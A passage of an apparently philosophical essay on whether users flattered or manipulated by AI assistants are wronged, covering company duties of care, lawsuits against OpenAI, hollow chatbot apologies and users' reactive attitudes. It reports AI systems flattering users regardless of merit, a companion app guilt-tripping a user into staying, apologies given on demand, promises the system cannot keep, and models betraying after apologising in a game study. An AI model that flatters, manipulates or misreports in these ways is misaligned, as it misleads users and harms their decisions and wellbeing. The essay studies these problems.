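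So he may belong in the top row after all, though only just. Turner also calls sycophancy an Aristotelian vice, but that does not by itself put all the flattered users in the left-hand column, because a vice is a fault in whoever has it and does not need a victim. A miser alone on an island, for example, is still a miser, although he has nobody to wrong.

The retired man can complain that he was wronged without showing that he suffered much. Imagine a free photography competition whose judges promise to comment on every picture. They never open the files, and they send every entrant the same letter praising their "extraordinary eye". An entrant who discovers this has lost nothing she would otherwise have had, but she can complain that the judges promised to assess her work and didn't. The retired man can make the same complaint if the makers of his assistant knew that it praised almost any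 poem and still offered it as a source of opinions.

The retired man's happy week does not weaken his complaint. Thompson distinguishes consenting to what somebody does from not minding it. A woman may not mind that her brother has taken her bicycle, although she never gave him permission. The retired man enjoyed the praise, but he did not agree to praise that was given regardless of how good his poem was. The man who asked for something lovely did agree to such praise, so nobody wronged him by giving it.

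In the goodbye case, the woman suffered only slight harm, losing half an hour's sleep and feeling some undeserved guilt. A user who enjoyed the extra conversation might say she wasn't harmed. But the woman had decided to leave, and the app used guilt to change her mind. If the company wrote the plea, or profited from such pleas and never checked for them, it wronged her whether or not she was tired the next day. If a model produced the plea once, despite careful testing, the case would be closer to one in which she was only harmed.

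### From resentment to wronging, and back again

It would be convenient if resentment and wronging always went together. A user could then find out whether somebody had wronged her by working out whether her resentment was accurate. The connection would have to hold in both directions:

1. If a user's resentment of someone is fitting, that party wronged the user.
2. If someone wronged a user, there is someone whom the user can fittingly resent.

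The first inference is plausible because resentment is fitting toward someone who has shown the resenter too little regard, and "too little" presumably means less than the resenter could demand. Thompson also notes that resentment, like wronging, is directed. The neighbours can be indignant on Stephanie's behalf about the broken promise, but it gives them no grounds for resentment of their own.

In Ho's example, Charlie walks away from the injured Jane, and Ho thinks she can resent him even if he had no duty to help. This seems to be a counterexample to the claim that resentment requires being wronged. But even without a duty to help, Charlie may have owed Jane something smaller, such as asking whether she was all right, which would have taken two seconds. If Jane could demand that much, he wronged her slightly. If she could not, her feeling is closer to disappointment than to resentment.

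A lucky flatterer is a harder case. Suppose the man at the bank who hates disappointing people praises a café plan without reading it. The plan happens to be excellent, so everything he says is true and the café makes money. The owner later learns that he would have said the same about any plan, and she resents him. The inference survives because she had asked him to assess her plan and he didn't. It would fail if he had owed her only true statements.

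The second inference is harder to defend. Suppose a man takes a woman's suitcase from an airport carousel because it looks exactly like his own and the name tag has come off. He has violated her claim to her property and has to bring the suitcase back, but he did not disregard her, so she would be mistaken to resent him. He still seems to have wronged her, even though his mistake was innocent, because her claim was to the suitcase itself and not merely to other people's best efforts to leave it alone.

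Good reasons, like innocent mistakes, can make resentment inappropriate even where someone may have been wronged. A woman who takes a stranger's rowing boat without asking, to reach a drowning child, does the right thing, and its owner would be heartless to resent her. *Moreau on Discrimination and Wrong* defends the view that an act can wrong someone even when it is not wrong, in a discussion of discrimination that somebody is justified in continuing. If that is correct, the woman may have wronged the boat's owner.

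The second inference therefore has to exclude excused and justified acts. Companies may be a further exception. Shoemaker denies that resentment fits a company, and in a case like the ferry disaster there may be no individual who was seriously at fault. If he is right, a company could violate a duty to the baker even though her resentment would fit nobody. So she cannot conclude that nobody wronged her just because she finds nobody whom her resentment fits.

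### What excuse and exemption each show

A man who takes someone else's suitcase by mistake has an excuse, but he still failed to do something he owed the owner. A three-year-old who wanders off with the suitcase has an exemption. She had no duty that she could have recognised or followed, so she did not wrong the owner, even though the owner lost a suitcase.

Whether reasonable ignorance means that no duty was broken, or only excuses breaking one, depends on the duty. The man violates the owner's claim to her suitcase even if his ignorance is reasonable. But if a company owed the baker only reasonable care, and reasonable people in January 2023 would not have expected flattery, then the company met its duty, so the table places that version of the business plan on the right. If the company had guaranteed that its assistant would always be candid, the same ignorance would only excuse it for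 breaking the guarantee, and the case would belong on the left.

Exemptions can be temporary. A patient who hits a nurse while delirious has duties to her for the rest of his life, but he could not grasp them at that moment. He may feel afterwards that he has something to put right. If present AI systems cannot recognise anybody's claims, the assistant had no comparable period of responsibility, so it never owed the baker candour.

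Thompson separates being an agent, which means acting on reasons, from being something that can wrong others and that others can wrong. Two agents might get in each other's way and predict each other's moves, as players do in game theory, without either owing the other anything. So an assistant that planned its praise to keep a user talking would be an agent, but that alone would not show that it had wronged her.

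The system's exemption from blame does not cover the company, although people sometimes dismiss complaints on the grounds that it is only software. If a railway put a three-year-old in charge of a level crossing and a car was hit, nobody would blame the child, but the railway would still be at fault because it should not have relied on someone unable to take care. Similarly, if an assistant cannot take a user's interests into account, its makers must do so, though this leaves open whether they did.

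### Which duty the maker violated

Dishonesty is a poor description of what went wrong with the baker's business plan, because nobody at the company told her that her forecast was realistic. A company would wrong the people it misled if it advertised an assistant as impartial when its own tests showed otherwise. But that would not explain the complaint of a user who never saw the advertisement and whose assistant never claimed to be candid.

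A duty of care in design fits the baker's case better. It requires a company to look for dangers its product is likely to pose to users and to take reasonable steps against those dangers. Financial loss is a plausible one, and Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) already listed two examples of it among reported harms. The duty less clearly explains what a company owes the retired man if care means preventing harm, because he suffered little or none.

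*Neglecting others and making it up to them* suggests, more broadly, that we wrong people when we fail to treat their status as moral agents as a strict limit on what we may do, and that compensation for damage is mostly a separate matter. The photography judges neglect their entrants in this way, because they treat people who asked for a judgement as people to keep happy. A company that knowingly offered the retired man empty praise would neglect him in much the same way.

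An app that pleads with users when they say goodbye exploits a known weakness. Considerate people find it hard to walk away from someone who says he needs them, and the app gains from that. Flattery could be exploitative too. Turner traces sycophancy to a human bias toward validation, and van der Rijt and colleagues think chatbots appear to be deliberately designed to make people treat them as human. But exploiting a weakness means using it for one's own ends. A shopkeeper who leaves his floor slippery is careless about customers with bad knees. He would be exploiting them if he polished the floor so that they would buy his walking sticks.

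OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, which suggests carelessness rather than exploitation. If a company found that flattery kept people subscribing and left it in for that reason, it would be exploiting them. The difference matters for resentment because carelessness shows too little regard for the baker's interests, while exploitation uses her wish for approval against her.

### Whether a duty to all users is owed to this one

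Even if AI companies have such duties, someone might object that the duties are owed to the public and not to the baker. Thompson mentions recycling as a practice that obligates people to produce a public good but does not give them obligations to one another. If you throw a bottle in the wrong bin, you may do wrong, but you do not wrong your neighbor. Perhaps a company that fails to reduce flattery likewise does wrong without wronging the baker, since it has never heard of her and she is one of a huge number of users.

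But a duty doesn't become impersonal because it is owed to many people. You owe it to everyone, including strangers, not to kill them, and a murderer wrongs his victim rather than humanity at large. Thompson observes that the rules of chess don't need rewriting when the number of players doubles. Similarly, a water company can owe clean water to each household it supplies, and a new household has the same claim once it is connected.

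The objection does limit what each user can demand. Developers cannot guarantee that a model will never flatter anybody, and pushing hard against flattery might make the model needlessly harsh to someone else. The baker therefore cannot reasonably demand that the assistant never flatter her, but she can demand that the developers take reasonable care to prevent flattery, because she is one of the people it is likely to mislead. A person who never uses the assistant can criticise the developers for failing to take that care, but he cannot complain that they were careless with him.

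A similar issue arose in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a New York case decided in 1928. Railway guards pushed a passenger onto a moving train and knocked a parcel from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and some scales at the other end of the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. She sued the railroad and lost. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that even if the guards had been careless toward the passenger, they had not wronged her, because nothing about the parcel suggested any danger to someone standing so far away. The baker is much closer to the danger than Palsgraf was, since bad advice about a business most obviously endangers the person who asks for it. A supplier whose bills she could not pay after the café closed would be more like Palsgraf.

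If the company owed each user reasonable care, it may also have wronged users whom the assistant happened to answer candidly. A pedestrian whom a drunk driver misses by a metre can be angry that he put her at risk. But most people would think he does something worse to a pedestrian he hits, and a user who got good advice from a carelessly tested assistant has at most a weak complaint.

### What the lawsuits claim

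Allan Brooks is one of many people suing OpenAI. By June 2026, a coordinated proceeding in California included at least 18 related cases against the company (IBTimes UK, *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*). That month, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI, and in September a federal judge sent the suit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 14 October, eight more states filed their own suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

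The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that ChatGPT was safe. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was manipulating users and making them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Four more suits by or for individuals were filed in a San Francisco court the same day. Two of those plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that ChatGPT psychologically manipulated them for months and that they developed psychosis as a result (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). OpenAI can contest these accounts. In a case brought in May over a student's fatal overdose, the company responded that he had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that was no longer available (Engadget, *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*).

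Many of the individual suits allege negligence, a defective design, or both. A negligence claim comes close to a claim of having been wronged, because the plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed her care, failed to take it and harmed her as a result. In a design-defect claim, broadly, she has to show that a product's design was unreasonably dangerous and injured her, and in many American states she can win without proving that anyone was careless. A company could therefore lose such a case even if nobody there had disregarded her. It could also win without the court deciding how it had treated its users. In October, OpenAI argued in three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT is not a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026), and a court that accepted this could reject a design-defect claim for that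 reason alone.

The states' suits also differ, because a state can usually act against misleading claims without showing that the company wronged any particular user. The baker and the retired man would have to sue for themselves, and both would struggle. Courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence and design-defect cases, so the baker might do better to claim that the company misled her. The retired man has no damage to plead in either kind of claim, although the company may have shown him as little regard as it showed her.

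## What a demand for apology asks for, and what anger can still do

The retired man may just want somebody to say sorry rather than pay damages, and the assistant is the easiest party to ask. If he tells it that it would have praised anything he sent, it will probably reply with something like "You're right, I'm sorry I flattered you." Whether that gives him what he wanted depends on what people are asking for when they ask for an apology.

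### What an apology contains

Suppose the niece who called her uncle's poem a masterpiece wants to make amends. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) summarises twelve features of what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. The niece would tell her uncle exactly what she had done and accept the blame, and she would be the right person to do so, as her mother would not. She would identify the injury as misleading him, rather than apologise for gushing. She would explain why it was wrong, in terms he shares, and treat him as someone able to judge the matter. She would express unqualified regret to him and not only to the rest of the family. She would undertake not to do it again and repair what she could, perhaps by reading the poem properly. She would mean what she said and feel some guilt.

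Few real apologies include everything on Smith's list. He treats it as a benchmark, so a mumbled "sorry, I was being soft" can still be an apology, and it may be enough for a small slight.

An apology also has to do more than report facts. If the niece told her uncle, in an impersonal tone, that her praise had been inaccurate and that she was responsible for it, both statements would be true, but she would not yet have apologised. Jeffrey Helmreich, whom Magnus and colleagues quote, argues that assertions alone cannot amount to an apology, which involves taking a stance toward the person one has wronged. On Hieronymi's account, resentment is a protest against the claim that it is acceptable to treat the victim this way. This suggests that by apologising, the wrongdoer takes back that claim, which nobody else can do for them.

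### When the chatbot says sorry

The assistant's sentence meets the easier requirements of an apology fairly well, since it names the flattery, makes no excuses and reaches the right person. But a bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold also names the fault and reaches the right people, and hardly anyone feels better for hearing it. The assistant's sentence fails the requirements that somebody has done wrong and regrets it. The assistant has no wrong to admit if it never owed the retired man candour, and its "I'm sorry" expresses no sorrow if it feels nothing.

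Even an apology that seems to accept the facts may be hollow. Magnus and colleagues report that a user told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its answers had cost the user $130, without mentioning the question. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and asked what the topic was, though it had no way of checking whether it had ever given the answer.

Magnus and colleagues conclude that chatbots can offer no more than the bank's recording does. They argue that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions and cannot make plans or build long-term relationships, though they acknowledge that some philosophers find belief-like states in language models and that some chatbots carry information from one conversation to the next. But to really apologise, the assistant would have to recognise that the retired man had a claim and regret having ignored it, and anything that could do that would also be a candidate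 for resentment. He therefore can't accept the apology as sincere while holding that the assistant is only software.

He could perhaps pretend that the chatbot is sorry. When a chatbot says that a museum closes at five, people can similarly treat the words as a statement and learn the closing time, without believing that the chatbot has told them anything in the full sense. But Magnus and colleagues point out that pretending a chatbot is sorry teaches the user nothing about the world. The pretence would be more useful if chatbots apologised more profusely for grave mistakes than for small ones, and didn't apologise when they had made none.

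### Apologising on demand

Current chatbots do not seem to be that selective. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models 210 questions about health, law, history and other subjects, then challenged the answers with prepared objections ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Of the 32,340 replies, 33% contained an explicit apology, and in 59% of those the model stuck to its original claim. Models apologised more often as the objections became firmer, from 22.5% to 42.4% of the time, although only the tone had changed. Since the objections came from templates, a model that stuck to its claim may well have been right to, but in that case it had nothing to apologise for.

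The assistant flattered the retired man by telling him what he wanted to hear, and its apology may do the same, since he now wants to hear that it was at fault. He could test the apology much as he tested the praise, by asking for a harsh critique of the poem in a new conversation and then complaining that the critique was too flattering. If the assistant apologised for that as well, its first apology would be worth no more than its praise.

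A more candid reply has the same problem. In Nautilus' *I Asked Claude Why It Won't Stop Flattering Me* (2026), an interviewer asked Anthropic's Claude how anyone could know that it meant its compliments, and Claude answered that the interviewer couldn't. It later said that its warmth didn't feel like a performance, but that this was "exactly what a well-trained sycophantic system would say". This is a good answer, but it is also the one an interviewer worried about flattery would most like to hear.

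The retired man might care less about sincerity than about whether the assistant will flatter him again. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied promises that a chatbot has no means of keeping, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a program that will not run again until the user writes. In one version of the test, the models had no tool for keeping such promises and no information about what they could do. Four small models failed in 45.9% of their responses, and a leading commercial-scale model failed in 4.4%. "I won't flatter you again" is also an empty promise if the next conversation starts from scratch with the same model. It is less empty within a single conversation, where the model can still draw on the text of the complaint, or in an app that stores its users' preferences.

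A model may not behave better after apologising, even when it could. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The researchers told a model that it had just betrayed a copy of itself, asked whether it wanted to apologise, and then asked for its next move. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised and then cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated in about 73% of trials where it had apologised and 41% where it had not. Mistral Large 3 cooperated after only about 48% of its apologies. Mistral also apologised when the other copy had betrayed it. In all thirty of those trials with no earlier history, both copies apologised and then betrayed each other.

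So an apology from some models is a fair sign of what they will do next. But the models made their next move straight after apologising, with the apology in the prompt, so the result offers little reassurance to a user who opens a new conversation next week. The models also hadn't betrayed anyone, though they often apologised when the researchers told them they had.

Developers could instead find out which apologies users like. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot had made a mistake, and asked them to compare apologies in pairs. People generally preferred an apology that explained the mistake to a bare "I'm sorry" or one that dwelt on feelings. But when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked solving problems, they preferred the apology that acknowledged how this might have felt. When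 it had invented a reference, they had no clear preference.

Ashktorab and colleagues left out flattery because they wanted mistakes that a user would plausibly notice and that the chatbot could correct. Chatbots' accounts of their own workings are unreliable, so a chatbot that flattered a user can't be relied on to explain why. Training chatbots to give the apologies people rate most highly would also be risky, because training on ratings is one of the ways they come to flatter people.

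### What companies have said

A company is better placed than its chatbot to apologise for flattery, because it can find out what happened and change the model. OpenAI's two posts about the GPT-4o update cover much of Smith's list. The company set out what it had done, called the release "the wrong call", accepted responsibility and named several of the dangers. Its published rules showed which principle it had failed to follow. It also withdrew the update. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 language models, cites a document that describes a training signal aimed specifically at the problem.

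The posts do less for individual users. Suppose a user quit her job because the updated model encouraged her. The posts would help her understand why it did so, but withdrawing the update would not get her job back. If Shoemaker is right, the company could not feel guilty about what happened to her either, although a manager who wrote to her could.

In its comment to *The New York Times* about Allan Brooks, OpenAI said that it was working on better model behaviour, but it did not admit that anything had gone wrong in his case or express regret. A company that expects lawsuits has reason to be guarded, since a plaintiff may quote its apology in court. But if OpenAI admits nothing, it hasn't taken back the claim that it was acceptable to treat him this way.

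By publishing figures on how often Claude flatters people who ask for personal guidance, Anthropic admits the flattery without apologizing for it. That may be enough if the company has taken reasonable care. A careful lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own owes the parents an account of what happened, and he will probably say he is sorry, but he has no wrong to repudiate.

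If the company that made the baker's AI assistant was careless, she could reasonably ask it for more than this. Someone authorized to speak for the company could tell her what it knew when she asked about her plan, admit that it should have tested for flattery, and explain what it has changed since. The company could also offer to compensate her for some of the £40,000.

### Making sense of what happened

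Many people come to terms with an injury without ever getting an apology. Rebera (2024), in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, argues that they do this partly by regulating their reactive attitudes, which means keeping or dropping their resentment as they learn more about the other party's actions, motives, status and character. For example, when the man with the spoiled dinner hears about the broken-down train, he stops resenting his friend and is no longer puzzled about why his friend would treat him so badly.

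Rebera thinks that AI can disrupt this process. The retired man might begin to resent the assistant, remind himself that it is software, and let the resentment go. Then the assistant apologises in words that sound as if somebody were there, and he is angry again. He can't settle the matter by learning about its motives, because he can't tell whether it has any. Rebera calls the result a hermeneutic harm, meaning one that has to do with interpretation, and regards it as additional to the first harm. It can occur even without a real responsibility gap, since someone who wrongly believes that nobody is responsible may be just as stuck.

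Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, define hermeneutic harm as emotional and psychological pain from a prolonged inability to make sense of an event in one's life. They compare it to the trauma that may follow a mugging, not to the mugging itself. They also cite a case far graver than any flattery, that of Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was murdered in South Africa under apartheid. She told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive."

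People can escape this state by changing either their understanding of the event or their expectations, so that the two fit. The retired man could decide that his poem deserved its praise and that only the praise for the limerick was a slip. Or he could stop expecting programs to judge poems. Either conclusion might let him move on, though the first is probably false. Rebera and colleagues accept that a false account can help in this way, and say that coherence matters more than truth for making sense of an event. That is a good reason not to judge whether someone's resentment is fitting by what would bring them peace.

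Explanations help only if people can use them. In one of their examples, a bank's AI system rejects a small business owner's loan application, and the bank sends her a huge data file that she doesn't know how to open. In another version, the bank manager invites her in, goes through the application with her and answers her objections. She may accept the decision even if she still thinks the criteria were unfair, because the manager has treated her as someone who matters. The baker might likewise get more out of half an hour with someone at the company than out of a long technical post, even an honest one.

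Rebera and colleagues argue from examples, so we can't tell from their work how often flattered users suffer this second harm. Probably most don't. Brooks's fear that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder looks closer to this harm, since he was still trying to work out what had happened to him. The harm also comes partly from confusion that clear thinking can reduce. A user who concludes that the assistant probably couldn't disregard her, but that its makers could and did, can direct her resentment at them.

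### Whether to voice anger that does not fit

Suppose the retired man accepts that his resentment of the assistant is probably unfitting, but he is still angry. He then has to decide on practical grounds whether to express his anger.

His anger might improve the model. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, suggest that chatbots could have a structured way of handling ridicule and other informal punishments, so that developers get better training data. For this purpose, "You praised two completely different poems in the same words" is more useful than a string of insults. But user feedback probably also helped make the withdrawn version of GPT-4o so flattering. If more people get angry at harsh verdicts than at kind ones, a company that trains its models on anger will make them flatter people more.

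He could also protest in public by posting the two verdicts side by side. The assistant may be unable to recognise his complaint, but other users, journalists and the company's staff can. Saying that he deserved better might also help him believe it, although he could say it to his daughter instead of the program that flattered him.

Anger at a chatbot can be convenient for the company that runs it. Ungless and colleagues discuss "agency laundering", in which people or companies use algorithms to distance themselves from outcomes they are responsible for. They think Air Canada attempted this in a dispute over what its chatbot had told a customer. The attempt failed because the ruling made the airline as responsible for the accuracy of its chatbot as for that of its website. But few complaints reach a ruling, and a user who has expressed her anger to the chatbot may feel that she has already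 complained.

An angry user may also go on treating the app as a person. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, when a companion app tried to keep people from leaving, their anger led them to write more to it. A user who waits for the app to admit what it did is still acting as if its opinion of her matters, and a tender apology may make her feel closer to it than before. The woman in the goodbye example would do better to delete the app and write to the company.

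A brief complaint that staff are likely to read therefore seems to have most of the benefits of anger and few of its drawbacks, while a long quarrel with the chatbot has mostly drawbacks. Neither the complaint nor the quarrel is evidence about whether the assistant disregarded anyone.

### The wish to punish AI systems

Some people want to punish AI systems as well as tell them off. In experiments by Lima and colleagues, which Ungless and colleagues review, participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and said they wanted to punish them. But they were largely unwilling to grant the systems assets or independence, which the researchers thought a system would need before anyone could punish it. Participants also doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deterrence, and thought it could help only to reform the system.

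Ferdig and Mishra found a less considered reaction. When a computer program gave participants an unfair share of a common fund, they were willing to give up some of their own reward to reduce the computer's, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it.

Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap" between what the law does about harms caused by AI systems and what the public wants. They cite Mulligan's argument that people harmed by robots can't choose to be satisfied by the punishment of someone other than the apparent cause. If Mulligan is right, fining the developer might leave the baker unsatisfied. But punishing the assistant might not satisfy her either. Legal scholars have suggested deleting AI systems or putting them to work for the public good, but people may not think deletion is bad for a program. Ungless and colleagues found very little research on what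 the public would accept as punishment, and the experiments they describe concern areas such as war, medicine and the division of money, not flattery.

If people mainly want punishment to reform an AI system, they might be satisfied with retraining, which is the company's job. A wish for revenge would be harder to satisfy. Ferdig and Mishra's participants were prepared to pay for revenge, then saw that the computer had lost nothing. Deleting a flattering model would also take it away from the people who are fond of it, as OpenAI found when it removed GPT-4o.

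### What someone can feel instead

Users can feel disappointed or frustrated without assuming anything about the assistant's mind. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, notes that people may feel frustrated when AI systems don't meet their expectations. The baker's frustration is fitting because her assistant failed at something its makers offered it for. Her regret that she didn't count the customers next door is fitting too, and she can have both feelings and still resent the company.

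Distrust fits whatever is unreliable, as long as it doesn't spread too far. The retired man has excellent grounds to distrust the assistant's opinion of poems, but much weaker grounds to distrust its spelling corrections. He has no new reason to distrust his daughter when she says she liked the poem about his brother.

Hurt is a harder case. Shoemaker's *Hurt Feelings* (2019) points out that Strawson included hurt feelings in his list of reactive attitudes, though nearly everyone who followed him has concentrated on resentment. The woman in the goodbye example might be more hurt than resentful when she realises that the app would have said "I need you!" to anybody. But being hurt by someone seems to presuppose that one could have mattered to them. If she could never have mattered to the app, her hurt is no more fitting than resentment. She might more accurately feel sad that she never had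 the friend she thought she had.

Some reactions to the assistant are more personal than frustration but stop short of holding it responsible. In the Blog of the APA, Williams suggests a stance between Strawson's objective attitude and full participation in a relationship. Someone who takes it judges the values a machine expresses and is personally involved with it, but doesn't treat it as a responsible member of the moral community. Williams compares this to the moral judgments people make about art and video games. A filmgoer can find a comedy mean-spirited without thinking that the reel has wronged her. The retired man could find the assistant's style smarmy in the same way, and he might be right.

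He can also redirect his resentment. *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?* treats abusive output from AI systems as evidence of poor oversight, not of malice in the machine. It makes an exception when someone deliberately uses a model to attack another person, because the insult then expresses the attacker's intention. Nobody used the assistant to mock the retired man, so poor oversight is the more plausible complaint. But he would need a reason to think the oversight was poor, such as evidence that the company knew about the flattery and didn't test for it. The strength of his anger at the assistant is not such a reason, and it would be unfair to turn that anger on an engineer just because the assistant was the wrong target.
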